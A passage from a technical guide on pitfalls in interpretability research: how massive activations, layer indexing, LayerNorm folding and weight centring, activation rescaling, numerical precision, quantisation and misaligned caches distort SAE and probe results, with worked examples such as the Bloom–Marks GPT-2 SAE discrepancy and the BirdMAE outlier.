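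In the Gemma row with the BOS token, the share falls only to 66.7% when the first position is dropped, but to 14.9% when Delisle and Tan exclude special tokens by name. Left padding would explain this difference. In a left-padded batch, most rows start with padding and the BOS token comes later, so code that drops position 0 leaves most BOS tokens in the data.

Massive activations also inflate the scores of SAEs. Let w be the share of variance along the dominant direction. If an SAE reproduces that direction almost perfectly, then

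unexplained share of all variance ≈ (1 − w) × unexplained share of the rest

In GPT-2, the dominant direction's share of the variance, w, is about 0.97, and the SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained missed about 14% of the remaining 0.03. They therefore missed only 0.0042 of the total and explained 99.6% of it. For Qwen-2.5-7B the reported figure was 99.96%, although the SAEs missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Both percentages are correct as variance explained, but they mostly measure how well the SAE copies a value that barely depends on the text.

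The same activations affect which features look important. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's loss rose when they removed each one, then looked for the top 50 in a second SAE trained from a different random start. In the most affected models, about 47 of the 50 had no match, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. When they removed the dominant direction before training the SAEs and added it back afterwards, 73 to 99.5% of the top features recurred in the second SAE for every model that had shown this pattern.

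This effect alone can make an SAE's score change with text length, because first positions make up a smaller share of a longer text. Delisle and Tan found that a published SAE for the model Pythia-160M missed 2.4% of the variance on texts of 128 tokens and 11.9% on texts of 2,049 tokens. Outside the dominant direction, the share it missed fell slightly, from 19.4% to 17.8%, so the overall figures make the SAE look much worse on long texts than it is. In an earlier case, a set of SAEs did fail on long texts, and the researchers investigated several other explanations before they identified text length as the cause.

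### Bloom's SAEs and the loss Marks could not reproduce

In February 2024, Joseph Bloom (2024), in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, released 12 SAEs with about 25,000 features each. Bloom had trained them on 300 million tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The model's normal loss was 3.3, and with any one of the SAEs in place it stayed below 3.6. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, evaluated two of them with separate code and posted the results under the announcement. They differed sharply from Bloom's, and a second attempt on OpenWebText did not help:

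| SAE and measure | Bloom | Marks, first attempt | Marks, on OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, loss with SAE | 3.33 | 5.95 | 6.45 |
| Layer 1, variance explained | 98.4% | 92% | 95% |
| Layer 1, active features per token | 14.7 | 17.5 | 15 |
| Layer 7, loss with SAE | 3.45 | 4.29 | 4.38 |
| Layer 7, variance explained | 93.1% | 82% | 86% |
| Layer 7, active features per token | 57.3 | 65.4 | 59.2 |

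Bloom's loss of 3.33 corresponds to a perplexity of 28, which would mean the SAE hardly harms the model. Marks's loss of 5.95 corresponds to a perplexity of 384, which would mean the SAE severely damages it. Yet the number of active features was similar in both evaluations, which suggested that both were at least running the same SAEs on roughly the right activations. Marks thought the bug was equally likely to be in Bloom's code or in the new code.

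**The variance formula.** Marks had already found one real mistake, in how Bloom's code calculated variance explained. The correct formula is:

variance explained = 1 − (sum of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (sum of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x is an activation, x̂ its reconstruction and x̄ the average activation. Bloom's code left out x̄ and used the sum of ‖x‖², which is larger unless the mean is zero. In an invented example, an error of 8 against a spread of 100 gives 92%, but if leaving out the mean raises the denominator to 160, the same error gives 95%. Bloom agreed, corrected the formula and got very similar results. This mistake could not explain the difference in loss, because the loss calculation does not use the variance.

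Marks next asked whether Bloom had included padding tokens in the loss, which would have made it look too low. Bloom replied that the data contained little padding. Bloom had first guessed that the published loss came from a small, unrepresentative batch at the end of training, but a new evaluation on more batches also gave a low loss. Bloom then generated text from the model with an SAE in place and found the text about as good as normal. That seemed to rule out losses as high as Marks's, but the test could have exposed the problem only if the generated texts had been long enough.

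Bloom now suspected Marks's set-up and gave an 80% probability that a simple bug would explain the difference. Bloom thought Marks had most likely taken activations from the wrong hook point, since these SAEs read the residual stream before each layer rather than after it. Marks had already checked that two libraries returned the same activations, and also proposed an identity substitution test, which should return the normal loss. Bloom also suggested that the data might differ, but the loss at layer 1 had been even worse on OpenWebText.

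**The decoder bias.** Marks invited Bloom to test one of Marks's own SAEs, and Bloom at first got terrible results. Bloom's code used a decoder bias, a learned vector b that the SAE subtracts from the activation at the start and adds back at the end:

x̂ = D · ReLU(E(x − b) + c) + b

E and D are the matrices that encode and decode the features, c is another learned vector, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Bloom concluded that Marks's SAEs did not subtract b at the start. To test this, Bloom added b to the activations beforehand, which cancelled the subtraction, and the results became reasonable. Bloom hoped this had been the only issue.

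Marks's code did subtract the bias, though. Marks pointed to the relevant lines and reported that shifting the inputs by the bias in either direction made Bloom's SAEs perform worse. Marks suspected that Bloom had mishandled the bias when converting the weights between codebases. Bloom then tested all of Marks's residual-stream SAEs, found that the supposed fix helped only some of them, and withdrew the explanation.

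**Text length.** Logan Riggs, another researcher, got results close to Bloom's with the same SAEs, then noticed that performance dropped sharply beyond 128 tokens. Bloom had trained and tested the SAEs on texts of exactly that length, while Marks had used texts of any length. GPT-2 accepts up to 1,024 tokens, so in a full-length text, seven-eighths of the tokens lie beyond the range the SAEs were trained on. Marks reproduced Bloom's numbers after cutting the texts to 128 tokens.

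So both sets of loss figures were right, but for different inputs. Bloom's showed how the SAEs performed on short texts, and Marks's showed how they would perform on ordinary documents. Marks suggested reporting the loss for both kinds of text.

Changing the decoder bias had looked like a solution because it turned bad numbers into reasonable ones. If Bloom had tested only the SAEs that improved, the two researchers might have stopped there, with a wrong explanation and a loss figure that still held only for short texts. An improvement shows that a change affected the results, but not that it removed the original fault. The text-length explanation passed a harder test, because Marks's own code reproduced Bloom's figures, as the explanation predicted, when only the length of the texts changed.

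Why length mattered is less certain. Marks had also trained SAEs for a small Pythia model on texts of at most 128 tokens, and those SAEs did not fail on long texts. GPT-2 adds a separate learned vector for each position, so an SAE trained on positions 0 to 127 was not trained on the vectors for later ones. Pythia uses rotary embeddings, which add no such vectors to the residual stream. One commenter thought that GPT-2's position vectors and the short training texts had caused the failure together, and that changing either would fix it. This explanation is most convincing for the SAE at layer 0, where the activation consists only of the token's embedding and its position vector. Marks mentioned another difference, which was that the Pythia SAEs' training texts had varied in length and were padded on the left.

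The comparison also revealed an error that both codebases shared. Squared reconstruction error is normally summed over all the numbers in an activation, then averaged over tokens. Bloom and Marks had both averaged over the numbers as well, as PyTorch's standard function does. This divided Bloom's errors by 768, the width of GPT-2 small, and the errors of Marks's Pythia SAEs by 512. Marks called the resulting figures "deceptively low". For example, the error of 0.11 that Marks had measured for Bloom's layer 1 SAE becomes about 84 when multiplied by 768. The factor cancels out in variance explained, but it matters in training, which balances squared error against a penalty for using many features. Anyone who corrected the formula would also have to increase the penalty by the same factor to keep that balance. Because both researchers had made the same choice, the error could not cause a disagreement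 between their results.

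## Are activations read at the right layer and on the right scale?

A researcher with the right model and tokens still has to choose where in the network to read activations. Libraries number layers differently, and some rewrite the weights when they load a model, which can change the activations without changing the predictions.

### Thirteen entries for twelve layers

Hugging Face's Transformers library can return the residual stream as a list named hidden_states. According to Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, the list holds the output of the embeddings followed by the output of each layer. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, which programmers number from 0 to 11, so its list has 13 entries. Here are some of them:

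| Entry | Output of | Input to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | embeddings | layer 0 |
| 1 | layer 0 | layer 1 |
| 6 | layer 5 | layer 6 |
| 7 | layer 6 | layer 7 |
| 12 | layer 11 | output matrix |

The output of layer n is therefore entry n + 1. A researcher who wants the residual stream after layer 6 but reads entry 6 gets the stream from before layer 6 ran.

Some users find the indexing of hidden states confusing. In the forum thread *Hidden states embedding tensors*, Trenton thought the documentation could mean that the embedding is at index 0 or at index 1. Another user confirmed that a 12-layer model returns 13 arrays. A later reply says that the order is reversed in facebook/opt-350m, but shows no code. Comparing entry 0 with the model's embedding output would show whether the embedding comes first.

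A layer number in a paper can be ambiguous too. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) uses activations from "layer 8" of GPT-2 small and describes it as three-quarters of the way through the network. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, so the activations are evidently the output of the ninth layer, numbered 8 when counting from 0. Someone who took entry 8 of the Hugging Face list would get the output of the eighth layer, two-thirds of the way through.

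The same mistake is easy to make with SAELens, a library for training and running SAEs. The example code in SAELens' *Usage Guide* uses an SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and reads the output of the module layers[12], which is entry 13 in hidden_states. The TransformerLens name for this location is blocks.12.hook_resid_post, where "post" means after the layer.

The last entry needs particular care, because a transformer normalises the residual stream once more before the output matrix. Hugging Face warns that some models normalise or otherwise process the last hidden state before returning it, but does not list those models. In *Last layer hidden state*, a user asked whether GPT-2's last entry is taken before or after this normalisation. The library's GPT-2 code takes it after, so the list contains the raw outputs of layers 0 to 10 but not that of layer 11. For any other model, a researcher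 can check by recording the last layer's output with a hook and comparing it with the last entry.

This matters for the logit lens, a method that applies the final normalisation and the output matrix to activations from earlier layers to rank possible next tokens. A loop that treats all 13 entries alike normalises the last one twice. LayerNorm also scales and shifts its result by learned amounts, so the second pass changes the vector. The code still returns a ranking of tokens for the last layer, but that ranking may not match the model's actual prediction.

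### Why the neighbouring layer looks right

*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) trains a single SAE on the activations from every layer of a model, partly because its authors expect vectors at adjacent layers to be relatively similar. The geometry of the residual stream makes this plausible. Suppose a layer adds a vector that is 30% as long as the current stream and at right angles to it. The cosine similarity between the stream before and after is then

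1 / √(1 + 0.3²) ≈ 0.96

A probe on the wrong layer can still score well. An off-by-one layer error hardly matters if the claim is only that the model represents the repeated name somewhere in its middle layers.

It matters much more when the claim is about where the model computes something. Suppose layer 6 identifies which name occurs twice, so probe accuracy jumps between entry 6 and entry 7. A researcher who reads entry numbers as layer numbers will credit layer 7. The researcher might then disable layer 7, which is the wrong layer, find that the model still does the task, and conclude that it has a backup mechanism.

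Layer mismatches can do more damage in interventions. Suppose layer 6 takes input x and outputs x + f(x). A researcher saves entry 6, which is x, and later writes it back with a hook on the output of layer 6. This deletes f(x), layer 6's entire contribution. If the saved vector comes from a different prompt, the measured effect mixes the change of prompt with the loss of that contribution. An identity substitution test would expose the mistake, because writing the activation back on the same prompt would change the model's output when it should not.

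Even a correct hook name can refer to different places in different models. In TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, names such as hook_attn_in normally refer to the residual stream before normalisation. In OLMo 2 and BERT-style models, which place their normalisation elsewhere in the block, the same names refer to the residual stream after attention. A script that uses the same hook name for GPT-2 and one of these models could therefore compare different stages of the computation.

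Published corrections of layer errors are hard to find. In the exchange about the GPT-2 SAEs, Bloom suspected that Marks had used the wrong hook point, but the cause turned out to be text length. A copy of EleutherAI's SAE library may contain a layer error. Its instructions name SAEs after layers, as in "layers.10", and pair them in order with the entries of hidden_states. If "layers.0" means the output of layer 0, every SAE receives activations from one layer too early. Nobody appears to have confirmed the error or traced it to a published result.

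The lack of corrections is only weak evidence that such errors are rare. A layer error often changes the scores very little, so authors have no reason to look for it, and readers can find it only if they have the code.

### Folding LayerNorm into the next matrix

Differences in scale often begin with a convenience. LayerNorm complicates the analysis of a model, so some libraries move part of it into the neighbouring weights. Written in full, LayerNorm is

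LN(x) = γ ⊙ n + β, where n = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the numbers in x, ε is again a tiny constant, and γ and β are learned vectors called the gain and the bias. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The block then usually multiplies the result by a weight matrix W and adds a bias b:

W(γ ⊙ n + β) + b = (W diag(γ)) n + (Wβ + b)

The matrix diag(γ) has the entries of γ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The right-hand side shows that a program can multiply each column of W by the matching entry of γ, add Wβ to b, and then remove γ and β from LayerNorm. This is called folding. Only the centring and scaling steps then remain, according to a comment in the code of TransformerLens' older interface.

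For example, let x = (2, 4, 6), so n is about (−1.22, 0, 1.22). Let γ = (2, 1, 1) and β = (0, 1, 0), and let W be the single row (1, 1, 2) with b = 0.

| | LayerNorm's output | Weights that follow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (−2.45, 1, 1.22) | (1, 1, 2), bias 0 | 1 |
| Folded | (−1.22, 0, 1.22) | (2, 1, 2), bias 1 | 1 |

The result and the residual stream x are the same in both cases. But a hook on LayerNorm's output records different vectors, so a probe or SAE trained on one kind will receive inputs unlike its training data if it is run on the other.

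Folding is useful for direct logit attribution, which splits a token's logit into contributions from individual blocks. The final residual stream is a sum, so a researcher can multiply each block's output by the output matrix separately. According to TransformerLens, raw weights give wrong attributions here. Suppose the W above produces a logit and one block writes (0, 1, 0) to the stream. Multiplying by the raw row (1, 1, 2) gives a contribution of +1. But LayerNorm first subtracts the mean, which turns the vector into (−⅓, ⅔, −⅓), and the gain turns the row into (2, 1, 2). The block therefore lowers the logit, with a contribution of −⅔ before division by the standard deviation.

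Even after folding, LayerNorm still divides by a standard deviation that depends on all the blocks together. Researchers usually hold it fixed when they calculate one block's contribution. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that direct logit attribution gives each component's exact direct effect in GPT-2 models retrained to work without LayerNorm.

### The same predictions from different activations

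Another common change, centring the weights that write to the residual stream, does alter the stream by removing its mean. A library can do this in advance without affecting what any block in GPT-2 computes, because every block reads the stream through LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean anyway.

Let P be the operation that subtracts a vector's mean from each of its numbers. The library applies P to the embeddings, the position vectors, and the output weights and biases of every attention and feedforward block. The starting vector x becomes Px. LayerNorm gives the same result for Px as for x, since the two have the same variance and LayerNorm would have subtracted the mean anyway. The first block therefore receives the same input as before. Where it used to write f, it now writes Pf, and the new stream is

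Px + Pf = P(x + f)

This is the old residual stream with its mean removed, so the same argument applies to each later block. The model makes the same predictions, but the recorded residual stream has changed at every layer.

Centring can affect an analysis considerably. The vectors (2, 4, 6) and (6, 4, 2) have a cosine similarity of 0.71. After centring, they become (−2, 0, 2) and (2, 0, −2), which point in opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −1. Their length falls from 7.48 to 2.83. In a vector of 768 numbers, the mean normally accounts for a smaller share of the length, so the effect is usually milder than here.

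Centring does not work for models with RMSNorm, because RMSNorm does not subtract the mean. It turns (2, 4, 6) into (0.46, 0.93, 1.39), but turns the centred vector (−2, 0, 2) into (−1.22, 0, 1.22). Centring would therefore change the next block's input and the model's predictions. Folding the gain still works, since RMSNorm also multiplies its result by a learned vector.

TransformerLens can make two further changes of this kind. It can centre the output matrix, which shifts all the logits for a prediction by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged. It can also move a bias out of the value vectors, which an attention head averages over earlier positions. The head's weights add up to 1, so adding a constant to every value vector adds the same constant to the average, and the library can add the bias after the averaging instead. This changes the recorded value vectors but not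 the attention block's output.

Two implementations of a model can pass a parity test on their output probabilities while their residual streams differ at every layer and token. So before moving an SAE or a probe from one implementation to the other, a researcher has to compare the activations at the hook point it uses.

Equivalent formulas can also give slightly different numbers because computers round. This matters most in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many feedforward blocks, called experts. A tiny rounding difference can change which experts a token goes to, and that can change the result much more. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that for one such model, Mixtral, tested at 16-bit precision, the absolute errors in the logits compared with the default model had a standard deviation of about 0.002. It recommends skipping the weight processing for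 these models.

### The new default in TransformerLens 3.0

For years, the usual way to load a model in TransformerLens folded LayerNorm and centred the writing weights and the output matrix. Larson (2026) announced in *TransformerLens 3.0* on 17 April that the recommended interface no longer does this. The old interface ran every model through the library's own transformer implementation, and Larson calls any divergence from the Hugging Face version "a latent source of bugs". The new one, TransformerBridge, wraps the Hugging Face model and keeps its raw weights. Users who want the old processing have to call enable_compatibility_mode.

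The change removes one source of error but creates a risk for anyone who updates an old project. According to TransformerLens' migration guide, blocks.0.hook_resid_pre still works under the new interface as another name for blocks.0.hook_in. A researcher could change only the line that loads the model and get arrays with the same names and shapes but different numbers. But according to the page on compatibility mode, the old names work only after the user calls the compatibility function. If that page is right, a script that skips the call should stop with an error. Even then, the function has an option that restores the old names without processing the weights.

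The function also changes the model's weights in place, and the only way to undo this is to reload the model. In an interactive notebook, activations recorded before and after the call can end up in the same data set.

An SAE trained on centred activations has seen only inputs with a mean of zero. If it receives raw activations instead, each input has an extra μ, its mean, in all 768 positions. The encoder takes a weighted sum of these positions, so each feature's input shifts by μ times the sum of that feature's weights. Training did not constrain those sums to be small, so some features may switch on or off. If the SAE's output still has a mean of zero, the missing mean also adds 768μ² to the squared error, which is 192 for a mean of 0.5. For a residual-stream SAE on GPT-2, subtracting each activation's mean before passing it to the SAE fixes the problem.

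The old default could also cause the opposite mismatch. SAELens warns that most SAEs are trained on raw activations and that the old processing "may break your SAE", and it recommends a loading function that leaves the weights alone. For an SAE on the residual stream, the danger comes from centring, because folding does not change the stream. RMSNorm models rule out centring, so this danger mainly concerns LayerNorm models such as GPT-2. SAEs trained on the output of a normalisation step are at risk in both kinds of model.

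Neither library's default is right for every SAE, so users need to know how the SAE's developer loaded the model. SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* advises developers that it is often best to turn off the centring of writing weights. Users can check the file of training settings that comes with SAEs trained with SAELens and shared on Hugging Face.

### Rescaling that the user must repeat

Some developers also rescale each activation before it enters the SAE. Gao and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, subtracted the mean of the activation's numbers and divided by the length of what remained:

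x̃ = (x − μ) / ‖x − μ‖

Anyone who uses their SAEs has to do the same. To put the reconstruction back into the model, they must also multiply it by the original length and add the mean back.

The formula resembles LayerNorm without its gain and bias, but produces a different scale. LayerNorm divides by the standard deviation, which is the length divided by the square root of the number of entries. For GPT-2 small, LayerNorm's output is therefore √768, or about 27.7, times as long as the SAE's input should be. A user who records activations after LayerNorm and assumes they are already normalised will supply vectors that point in the right direction but are too long.

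Such a mistake may not be obvious from the features. These SAEs keep a fixed number of the strongest features, so the number of active features stays the same even when the scale is wrong. If the input is 100 times too long, the features' values also grow about 100-fold, but many of the same features may still be the strongest. The ranking is not exactly the same because the SAE first subtracts a learned vector suited to inputs of length 1, which barely changes an input of length 100. A researcher who looks only at which features are active could see a list that looks sensible but has some wrong entries.

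Forgetting to restore the length afterwards does more visible damage. Suppose the residual stream has length 100 and the next layer normally adds a vector of length 30. If the researcher replaces the stream with a reconstruction of length 1, the next layer normalises its input and so computes roughly the same vector. But it then adds that vector to a stream of length 1, so the earlier layers contribute very little to the sum. The model's loss should rise sharply, so measuring the loss is a good check for this mistake.

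Rescaling also changes what an error figure means. With raw activations, the massive values at position 0 can dominate the squared error, whereas each token counts about equally when every activation has length 1. Gao and colleagues calculated their errors after rescaling, so they are not directly comparable with errors on raw activations, even for the same layer of the same model.

A developer can sometimes spare users this step. SAELens has an option that rescales activations before they enter the SAE. If a method multiplies every activation by the same constant, the developer can build that constant into the SAE's weights after training. The method of Gao and colleagues doesn't allow this, because the length differs from one activation to the next.

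### The outlier in BirdMAE

OSU NLP Group's *Debugging Bird-MAE Activations* describes a case in which the raw residual stream was the problem. When a researcher trained SAEs on activations from BirdMAE, a transformer for birdsong, about 80% of the features were dead from the start, meaning they never became active.

The researcher compared 300,000 activations from layer 14 of BirdMAE's 24 layers with 300,000 from DINOv3, an image model known to behave well. Each activation had 1,024 values. A histogram of BirdMAE's values showed a separate cluster far to the right, all from dimension 296 (index 295 in the code, which counts from 0). Values in that dimension ranged from about 2,550 to 4,625, while the others mostly stayed between −10 and 10. Even if all 1,023 other values were 10, a value of 2,550 in dimension 296 would account for 98% of the vector's squared length.

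This probably explains the dead features. The SAE kept only the strongest features for each activation, and a feature's strength depended almost entirely on its weight for dimension 296. It would then keep the same few features for every input.

The researcher traced dimension 296 through the network to find the source of the outlier. Its value was normal after the embedding step and jumped to about 2,200 in the first block. The attention output in that block looked normal, but the feedforward output did not, and the feedforward weights for this dimension were unusually large. The recording code was correct. BirdMAE worked despite the outlier because its later LayerNorms had gains close to zero for this dimension, so the blocks hardly received it.

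The researcher fixed the problem by recording activations after the LayerNorm that precedes each feedforward block, and SAE training then worked normally. The fix depended on LayerNorm's learned gain, because the division alone would have left a value of about 32 in dimension 296 and values smaller than 0.2 in the others. If a library had folded the gain into the next matrix, a hook at the same place would have recorded the outlier again. Scaling the raw activations to unit length would not have helped either, since it shrinks all 1,024 numbers by the same factor.

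Recording after LayerNorm instead of from the raw residual stream changes what the SAE describes, so OSU NLP Group's general recommendation to do this is too broad. Activations recorded after LayerNorm show what one feedforward block receives, while the residual stream contains what the model passes on to all later layers. A reconstruction written back after LayerNorm directly affects only that one block. Delisle and Tan's method of setting the dominant direction aside during SAE training is better suited to studying the residual stream itself.

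## Do stored activations still match the running model?

Researchers cache activations so they don't have to run the model again for every analysis, but the caches take up a lot of space. A single hook point in GPT-2 small produces about 230 billion numbers for the 300 million tokens in Bloom's SAE training data. Storing them takes 922 gigabytes at 32 bits each, or half that at 16 bits.

Months later, a researcher may combine this cache with the live model, for example by using a probe trained on cached activations to monitor new text. This works only if the model still computes roughly the same activations for the same input. The live activations can drift from the cached ones, and even cached values that are exactly right can be paired with the wrong text or label.

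### Why the same text gives different numbers

A new model revision or a changed default, like the one in TransformerLens 3.0, can make a cache out of date. Activations can also change when the weights and formulas stay the same, because computers round their results and the order of additions affects the rounding.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16. Just above 1, the numbers this format can represent are 1/128, or about 0.0078, apart. The two small numbers add up to 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so adding them first gives a total of 1.0078. If they are added to 1 one at a time, each is less than half the gap and is rounded away, so the total stays at 1.

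A GPU adds up thousands of products to compute each number in an activation, and it splits this work into parallel parts. The split depends on the GPU, the software and the shape of the data, including the batch size, so the same text can produce slightly different activations in a batch of 4 and a batch of 16. Willison (2025) quotes a post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab that attributes most of the variation in online language models to this effect, since the batch size depends on how many people are using the service.

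Most of this variation is repeatable. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports bit-identical results after fixing the GPU type, software versions, weight format, batch size and division of work between GPUs. The only random differences came from a few routines for compressed weights, where parallel processes add to the same total in whatever order they finish. If stored activations differ from the live model's, the set-up has usually changed.

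To measure the disagreement, *The Blind Spots of Detection* (2026) uses the relative distance between the old activation h and the new one h′:

relative distance = ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖

By this measure, Cankaya found that updating CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs, from version 11.8 to 12.1 changed the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B by 1 to 5%. Updating from 12.8 to 12.9 did not change them. Precision and weight format had the largest effects overall, followed by the attention routine, then the type of GPU. Batch size mattered less.

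### What bfloat16 loses

A floating-point format stores a number as a power of two times a fraction with a fixed number of bits. With m bits for the fraction, the numbers between 2^e and 2^(e+1) are 2^(e−m) apart. Bfloat16 has 7 bits, so its numbers between 512 (2^9) and 1,024 are 2^(9−7) = 4 apart. In the same range, float16, with 10 bits, has a spacing of 0.5, and float32, with 23 bits, has a spacing of about 0.00006.

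Suppose one coordinate of the residual stream is 600 and the next layer adds 1.5. The next value above 600 that bfloat16 can represent is 604, so 601.5 is rounded back to 600. After ten layers that each add 1.5, the coordinate is still 600, when it should be 615. If the model runs in float32 and the researcher converts only the saved copy to bfloat16, 615 is rounded to 616, an error of 1 instead of 15.

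Most coordinates are far smaller, so their rounding errors are smaller too. Rounding moves a number between 1 and 2 by at most 0.004. A probe also adds up many coordinates, which limits the effect of an error in any one of them. If a direction of length 1 spreads its weight evenly over 4,096 coordinates, each gets a weight of 1/64, and an error of 2 in one coordinate shifts the score by only 0.03. Rounding affects a direction more if it depends mainly on the large coordinate, but massive activations hardly vary between texts, so little information is usually lost.

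Rounding does much more damage when all the numbers are large and the information lies in their small differences. Salishev, Volkovich and Granichin (2026), in *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks*, found this in the logits of Pythia-70M. The median logit is 1,061. Near that value, bfloat16 numbers are 8 apart, but the logits of the top two tokens typically differ by 0.73. Running the model in bfloat16 raised its loss from 4.55 to 6.68, and the output matrix caused most of the increase. With the weights in bfloat16 but the arithmetic in float32, the loss was 4.56. Centring the output matrix beforehand would remove the large offset that the logits share and should avoid most of this damage.

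Rounding can also hide differences. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), about half of the measured perturbations in 16-bit formats were exactly zero because the underlying error was smaller than one rounding step.

### How much activations and probes change

The most direct evidence comes from *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026), which tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B with different batch sizes and number formats. In bfloat16, changing only the batch size changed the activations at the last prompt token by a median of 1.3% in Llama, 1.0% in Qwen and 0.5% in Gemma. In float16, the change was about one-eighth as large for Llama and Qwen, which matches that format's smaller rounding steps. In float32, nearly all of these two models' prompt activations were bit-for-bit identical across batch sizes.

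Gemma failed completely in float16, which cannot represent numbers above 65,504. Khatri found that 80% of the stored arrays contained only NaN ("not a number") values, which are easy to notice. The activations after the third block still looked normal, but those for generated text were meaningless because the model had chosen its tokens from invalid logits. Someone who had cached only that block could have missed the failure.

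Khatri also trained probes to recognise positive film reviews and spam messages, and counted how often a probe's verdict on the same example changed between two runs:

| Token the probe reads | Verdicts that changed | Where generated tokens matched | Where they differed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 |
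| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 |

The probes were very stable as long as the text stayed the same. Their verdicts changed mainly because the model wrote different text, even though it always chose the most probable token. In bfloat16, a new batch size changed the first generated token in 2.1% of cases, and by the 20th token the two runs differed in 25% of cases. In float32, a new batch size changed no tokens and none of 201,960 probe verdicts.

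Accuracy can understate how many verdicts changed, because a verdict that becomes wrong can cancel out one that becomes right. At the 20th token, nine times as many verdicts changed as the accuracy figure suggests. Both tasks were fairly easy, though, and the batches were small. Khatri expects safety monitors to be more affected, since they handle harder cases and must raise few false alarms.

Differences between runs grow with the length of the text. Yuan and colleagues gave models the same problems under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With one reasoning model running in bfloat16, over 90% of the answers to a set of mathematics problems diverged at some point, compared with 2.2% in float32. The answers often diverged at a token where two candidates were almost equally likely. In one run, "have" had a probability of 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%, but in another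 run "know" was more likely.

The same model's accuracy on the AIME'24 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. That test has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, a larger set, the standard deviation was about 1 point.

### SAE features and patching

Quantisation can cause much larger changes than a new batch size. It rounds the model's weights to a few levels to save memory. With 4 bits, for example, a group whose largest weight is 0.7 has levels 0.1 apart, so a weight of 0.04 becomes zero.

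Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, passed the activations of full-precision and quantised models through the same SAE. A feature counted as surviving if its values before and after quantisation had a correlation above 0.9 across the same tokens.

| Bits per weight | Pythia-70M: features that survived | Pythia-70M: change in perplexity | Gemma-2-2B: features that survived | Gemma-2-2B: change in perplexity |
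|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | +1.0% | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | +2.3% | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | +14.7% | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | +71.2% | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 14.5% | +371.1% | 12.4% | +46.1% |

Findings about individual features will mostly carry over at 8 bits, but a researcher would have to check them again at 4 bits. The percentages depend on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.8, the share of Pythia features that survived at 6 bits rises from 62% to 80%. Duan also used simple rounding, while common methods such as GPTQ and AWQ do more to reduce the errors.

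Duan stresses that at 7 bits Gemma's perplexity improved while 19% of its features degraded. But Gemma's perplexity before quantisation was 459, or 46 when Duan gave the model more context. Owen and colleagues measured a perplexity of 8 on Wikipedia text with a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token and 57 without one. A missing BOS token could explain at least part of Duan's high baseline, in which case the Gemma features came from a model that was already working badly. The Pythia results don't have this problem.

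Nobody appears to have measured how SAE features respond to a change of batch size or precision alone. The effect on reconstruction is probably small. A relative distance of 1% amounts to 0.01% of an activation's squared length, while the SAEs that Kissane and colleagues trained for chat models left 21 to 31% of the variance unexplained. Individual features close to their threshold could still switch on or off.

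There also seems to be no published measurement for activation patching, where rounding could distort small effects. In the example about John and Mary, " Mary" has a logit of 18.09. Bfloat16 values in that range are 0.125 apart, so the logit is stored as 18.125. If patching lowers the true logit by 0.02, the stored value doesn't change, but a drop of 0.03 changes it to 18, so the effect appears to be 0.125. Averaging over many prompts reduces such errors, but a ranking of attention heads by tiny effects on a few prompts could mostly reflect rounding.

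Ordinary drift is harmless for many studies. A probe with a wide margin between its two classes will classify the same text almost identically. Drift matters more for scores close to a threshold and for methods that compare nearest neighbours. In Khatri's bfloat16 runs, changing the batch size replaced about one in twenty nearest neighbours. Drift matters most when a researcher regenerates long texts and assumes they match the cached ones.

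### The right numbers in the wrong rows

Misalignment can ruin a result even if every stored number is correct. Suppose a script records activations from 10,000 texts but skips text 8,001 because it is too long. If the list of labels still includes that text, every later activation gets its neighbour's label. A probe that is right 90% of the time on correctly labelled rows will agree with random labels about 50% of the time. If the labels are balanced and in random order, its measured accuracy is about

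0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%

A researcher could mistake this bug for a slightly weaker finding. Shuffling all the activations without shuffling the labels to match would lower accuracy to 50%, and the researcher might conclude that the model doesn't represent the property at all.

Truncation causes a different mismatch. If the software cuts texts to 128 tokens, the last stored activation of a longer text comes from the middle of a sentence, while the label may depend on how the text ends. Many caches join all texts into one list of tokens. With 128 tokens per text, position 5 of text 10 is row 10 × 128 + 5 = 1,285, counting from 0. If someone removes the padding tokens to save space, that formula gives the wrong rows.

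SAE training does not reveal whether activations are misaligned with their tokens, because it needs neither token labels nor the original order. The reconstruction loss and variance explained can both be correct, so the error appears only when the researcher looks up which tokens activate a feature. If the list of tokens is off by one, a feature that responds to " Mary" may seem to respond to " and".

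To detect shuffled rows in the cache, the researcher has to run the tokens recorded for individual rows through the model and compare the resulting activations with the stored ones. Comparing the cache's overall mean and variance with the live model's will not reveal shuffling, because row order affects neither.

### What a cache should record

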